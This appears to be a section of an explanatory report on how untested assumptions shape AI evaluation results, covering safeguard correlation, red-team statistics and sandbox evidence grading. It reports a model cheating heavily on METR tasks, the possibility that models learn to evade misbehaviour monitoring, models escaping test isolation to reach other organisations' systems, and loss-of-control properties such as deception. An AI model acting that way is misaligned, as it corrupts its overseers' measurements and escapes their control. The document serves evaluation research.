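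## How untested assumptions change the conclusion

When evaluators have no long-term result to compare with a test, their conclusion depends partly on unchecked assumptions. Sometimes a single assumption decides the result. In June, METR (2026) reported three estimates of how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was, all from the same test runs: about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

### One model, three estimates

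These figures are *time horizons*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was hard to measure because METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids.

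| How METR scored attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Each way of scoring cheating depends on an assumption about what the model could have done honestly. Scoring it as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Scoring it as success assumes that it could have, or that cheating works just as well in practice. Excluding the attempts where the model cheated assumes that those tasks were no harder for it than the rest. If it cheated mostly when it was stuck, excluding those attempts makes it look more capable than it is.

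METR considers none of the three numbers robust, because the result depends heavily on how it detects and scores cheating. Excluding the cheating also removed all data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, nearly six years of full-time work. Even 270 hours is far beyond what the tasks can measure. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR adds that the prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced different estimates.

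Whether this matters depends on the question. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol looks less capable than Mythos Preview in the first row and far more capable in the third. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the first estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly wanted to know whether the model could fully automate AI research, and concluded that it couldn't, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable, but it replaces one assumption with another, that the model follows the trend, which would be false for the first model to break it.

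A second assumption concerns how much of a model's misbehaviour monitoring catches. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported overt misbehaviour, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. But METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Suppose a company finds 50 incidents with one model and 20 with the next. If its monitoring catches half of all incidents both times, the true number fell from 100 to 40, but if the share it catches fell from 50% to 20%, the true number is still 100.

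Scoring can distort results even when no model cheats. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists examples from several evaluation groups. A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% on one set of tasks, and overly strict grading understated Opus 4.5's by 17% on another. Scoring can also overstate performance. The software's maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed a well-known programming benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues want testers to read the logs of what an agent did, because a score doesn't show why it passed or failed.

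### When safeguards fail together

People often assume that safeguards fail independently. Suppose a harmful action has to get past a filter, an AI monitor and a human reviewer, and each misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are unrelated, 1 in 1,000 harmful actions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three.

But suppose 2% of harmful actions defeat all three, perhaps because they look exactly like routine maintenance. Let *q* be each safeguard's overall miss rate and *c* the share of actions that defeats all of them. Among the remaining 1 − *c*, each safeguard misses a share (*q* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). If those other misses are independent, the total that gets through is

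*c* + (*q* − *c*)³/(1 − *c*)² = 0.02 + 0.0005 ≈ 0.02,

or about 1 in 50. That is twenty times as many as before, although each safeguard still misses exactly 10%. Testing them one at a time would give the same results in both cases. Nor does it help much if the safeguards agree that an action is harmless. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, warns that different supervisors may rely on the same wrong information or overlook the same risks.

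The part of the miss rate that all three safeguards share can grow slowly. The company might rebuild its filter and its monitor on the same underlying model, or the reviewer might start to trust the monitor's verdict. Meanwhile, developers fix the ordinary failures they see, so each safeguard's overall miss rate stays at 10%. If the shared part grows from 2% to 5%, about 1 harmful action in 20 gets past all three safeguards, but a company that tracked only their separate miss rates would see no change.

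To find out, the company has to test the safeguards together. If it sends 600 independent harmful test cases through all three and none gets past, it can be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below 0.5%. This result doesn't depend on how the safeguards' failures are related. If the shared part were 2%, about 12 of the 600 would get through. But the test cases must resemble real harmful actions, and the company has to repeat the test because the shared part can grow over time.

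The prescribed result of 0.8 in the filter-and-reviewer example comes from multiplying the two miss rates, which also assumes that the filter's misses and the reviewer's misses are independent. If the two actions that the reviewer would miss are among the four that the filter misses, both get through, as they would without the filter. If the filter catches both, none get through. The prescribed result could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 2 even if the reviewer's vigilance stays the same. A tester can check this quickly by giving the reviewer the actions that the real filter missed.

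Assumptions about the test environment can also be wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) both describe evaluations in which models reached the internet and gained access to other organisations' systems. In OpenAI's case, isolation controls had failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that company's incidents to a misconfigured third-party test environment.

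### Three conditions for a red-team result

In a red-team test, a model may produce no harmful replies at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives three conditions for concluding from such a result that the model is safe in use:

- *Statistical sufficiency*: the test has enough cases to tell a safety-relevant difference from chance.
- *Distributional validity*: the test cases represent what the model will meet in use.
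- *Structural generalization*: the model passes because it avoids the harm itself, and would also pass if the tester put the requests differently.

Kaur works out the first condition by comparing two possible harm rates. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. The chance of seeing no harmful replies in 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, is about 0.5% at the higher rate and 7.4% at the lower. A clean result therefore favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favours the lower one by only 1.3 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

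The amount of evidence needed to release a model depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose an unsafe model fails at twice the rate of a safe one, and the two rates seem equally likely before testing. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a test with no failures has to favour the lower rate by 100 to 1. That takes 915 prompts when the higher rate is 1%, but about 92,000 when it is 0.01%.

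These figures hold only if the prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain variations on a few templates. Kaur corrects for this with the same formula used for reviewers who share an office. If each template has 25 variations and the correlation between them is 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. On a rough calculation, the 14 to 1 ratio then falls to about 2 to 1.

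A clean test result puts a limit on harm only among prompts like those in the test. Applying that limit to real use requires an assumption that links the two, and testing more prompts can't establish that link. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This shows that the benchmark prompts don't resemble ordinary use, but they could still resemble real attacks, of which Kaur found no large public collection.

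Kaur's sample sizes are based on assumed harm rates because few measurements have been published. The sample sizes also apply mainly to fixed lists of prompts. If a skilled attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure is 9 to 1 evidence that the model is acceptable. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence if the higher harm rate were 0.1%. But the tester has to know both of the attack's success rates, and laboratories almost never publish the rate for unsafe models. They could measure it on model organisms, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend for checking safety tests.

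The filter test can fail all three conditions. If the company tested the filter on only 10 harmful actions and it caught 6, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is 26% to 88%. At 26%, the filter does net harm if the reviewer catches less than 73% of the harmful actions it misses. At 88%, it can't do net harm even if the reviewer catches nothing, unless the agent takes more harmful actions. If the filter caught 60 out of 100, the interval narrows to 50–70%, and the reviewer's break-even catch rate is between 33% and 60%.

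The second condition might hold on the day of the test and fail later. The recorded actions come from a time when users hadn't learned to word their requests around the filter, and when the reviewer saw 10 harmful actions per 1,000 instead of 4. The third condition fails if the filter reacts to certain phrases, or if the reviewer has learned to recognise planted test cases. Collecting more recordings of the same kind makes only the first of Kaur's three conditions easier to meet.

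### The weakest necessary evidence

A *sandbox* is a controlled environment for testing an AI system with limited risk. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a rule for how far its results can support a claim about real use. They grade fifteen kinds of evidence as strong, moderate, weak or absent. For a claim *D*, let Rel(*D*) be the kinds of evidence that it can't do without, and *e*(*d*) the grade for each. The support for the claim is then at most

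ℒ(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), over all *d* in Rel(*D*).

In one example, an agent completes many tasks with practice versions of websites and tools, and someone concludes that it can safely use real accounts. The test is well documented and easy to repeat, but there is no evidence that permission checks would contain the agent's actions on a real account. The claim therefore gets the grade "absent", and running more practice tasks wouldn't raise that grade. The test can still support the narrower claim that the agent completes tasks with the practice tools.

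The rule also separates three claims that a company might make about its filter. The grades here are illustrative.

| Claim | Weakest necessary evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocked 60 of 100 recorded harmful actions | The count itself | Strong |
| With the filter, about 0.8 harmful actions per 1,000 get through at first | The reviewer's catch rate on what the filter misses, which the company assumed | Weak |
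| The filter will still be better than nothing in six months | The reviewer's catch rate after months with the filter | Absent |

None of the fifteen kinds of evidence specifically covers how people change, so the reviewer's vigilance has to count as evidence that results carry over to real use. However, Singh and colleagues list human behaviour as an unsolved problem. Operators can hide a system's failures or become part of the safeguard even if the test leaves them out.

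The grades are not probabilities, and strong grades for every kind of evidence don't prove a claim. There could be strong evidence that each of the three safeguards above has a 10% miss rate, while 1 harmful action in 50 gets past all three. Someone also has to decide which kinds of evidence are necessary. Singh and colleagues forbid leaving out a kind of evidence because its grade is inconvenient, but they accept that the choice takes judgement when no standard specifies what to include.

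A company can sometimes change the safeguard so that its claim no longer relies on the weak evidence. For example, it could switch to the 90% filter, whose worst-case bound doesn't depend on the reviewer.

The rule shows which evidence is missing but not how much it matters. A weakly supported assumption may be harmless if no plausible value would change the decision.

### Evidence about loss of control

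In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) applied similar grading to published research. The paper defines loss of control as a situation where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. The researchers reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as strategic deception and the ability to replicate without help. Three of them rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment.

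No study got the top rating for external validity. Most used artificial situations or strong prompting, so they show what models did in an experiment more reliably than what models will do in use. Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability. They think responsible researchers may never achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties. For instance, nobody should let a model copy itself across the open internet to see whether it can. Weak evidence may therefore reflect the limits of safe research rather than a low risk.

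Uuk and colleagues also checked how much their conclusions depended on how strict the raters were. Five of the eight properties fell from "weakly plausible" to "speculative" under stricter rating. Only situational awareness, a model's ability to understand and use facts about itself and its circumstances, changed direction. It was "highly implausible" under strict rating, "weakly implausible" under the actual rating and "weakly plausible" under lenient rating. Much of the disagreement is over whether the models really knew about themselves or had memorised similar material. They therefore recommend first improving how this property is measured.

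The review covers models only up to mid-2025. Since then, GPT-5.2 has recognised nearly every scheming test as a test. Telling tests from real use is part of situational awareness, so a newer review might well reach a different rating. The three raters also weren't fully independent, because they relied partly on the same AI-generated assessments of the studies, and a majority vote can't correct an error that all three took from those assessments. The review also leaves out cases in which people gradually hand decisions to AI, the kind of slow change that tests of a single model are least likely to capture.

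### Finding where the decision reverses

An evaluator rarely has time to test every assumption, but can often calculate how wrong each one would have to be to change the decision. Suppose 2 harmful actions per 1,000 get through without the filter, and the company will install it if fewer would get through with it. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Value in the prescribed test | Value at which the filter stops helping |
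|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's catch rate with the filter | 80% | 50% |
| Harmful actions per 1,000 with the filter | 10 | 25 |
| Reviewer's catch rate without the filter | 80% | 92% |
| Filter's catch rate | 60% | 0% |

As the last row shows, measuring the filter's catch rate more precisely won't change the decision as long as the reviewer keeps catching 80%, because any filter that blocks something is then better than no filter. The filter's catch rate is also the easiest number to measure, and a company could spend its whole testing budget on it. It becomes important only if the reviewer's catch rate may fall.

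How urgently an assumption needs testing depends on how likely it is to change, as well as its distance from the reversal point. The third row is only 12 points from reversal, but a reviewer who has caught 80% for years is unlikely to start catching 92% without help. The first row is 30 points away, but catch rates did fall in Anthropic's planted-command study. The company should therefore start by testing the reviewer's catch rate in the first row. It should test the number of harmful actions next, because it might give a trusted agent riskier work.

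Two assumptions can also reverse a decision together when neither would do so alone. If the reviewer's catch rate falls to 65% and the agent takes 15 harmful actions, 15 × 0.4 × 0.35 = 2.1 get through, and the filter does net harm. Either change would have to be much larger to reverse the decision by itself. This is a reason to calculate the result for pairs of assumptions that are likely to change at the same time.

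The reversal points apply to only one decision. If a regulator's limit is 5 harmful actions per 1,000, the worst-case bound of 4 meets it, so the first row no longer matters unless the agent takes more harmful actions. Other assumptions are either true or false. For example, before the run begins, testers need to verify that the test environment is cut off from the internet.

The remaining step is to put the assumptions into the conclusion. Singh and colleagues recommend stating what the system did, in which environment and under which assumptions, and then how far this supports the claim about real use. "The filter reduces harmful actions by 60%" leaves all of that out. The company could write instead:

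"The filter blocked 60 of 100 harmful actions recorded in March. We expect it to be better than no filter if the agent takes no more harmful actions than before and reviewers catch at least half of those the filter misses. We haven't yet measured the reviewers' catch rate with the filter in place, but we will after four weeks and again after six months."

A manager who later measures a catch rate of 45% can tell from this wording that the conclusion no longer holds.
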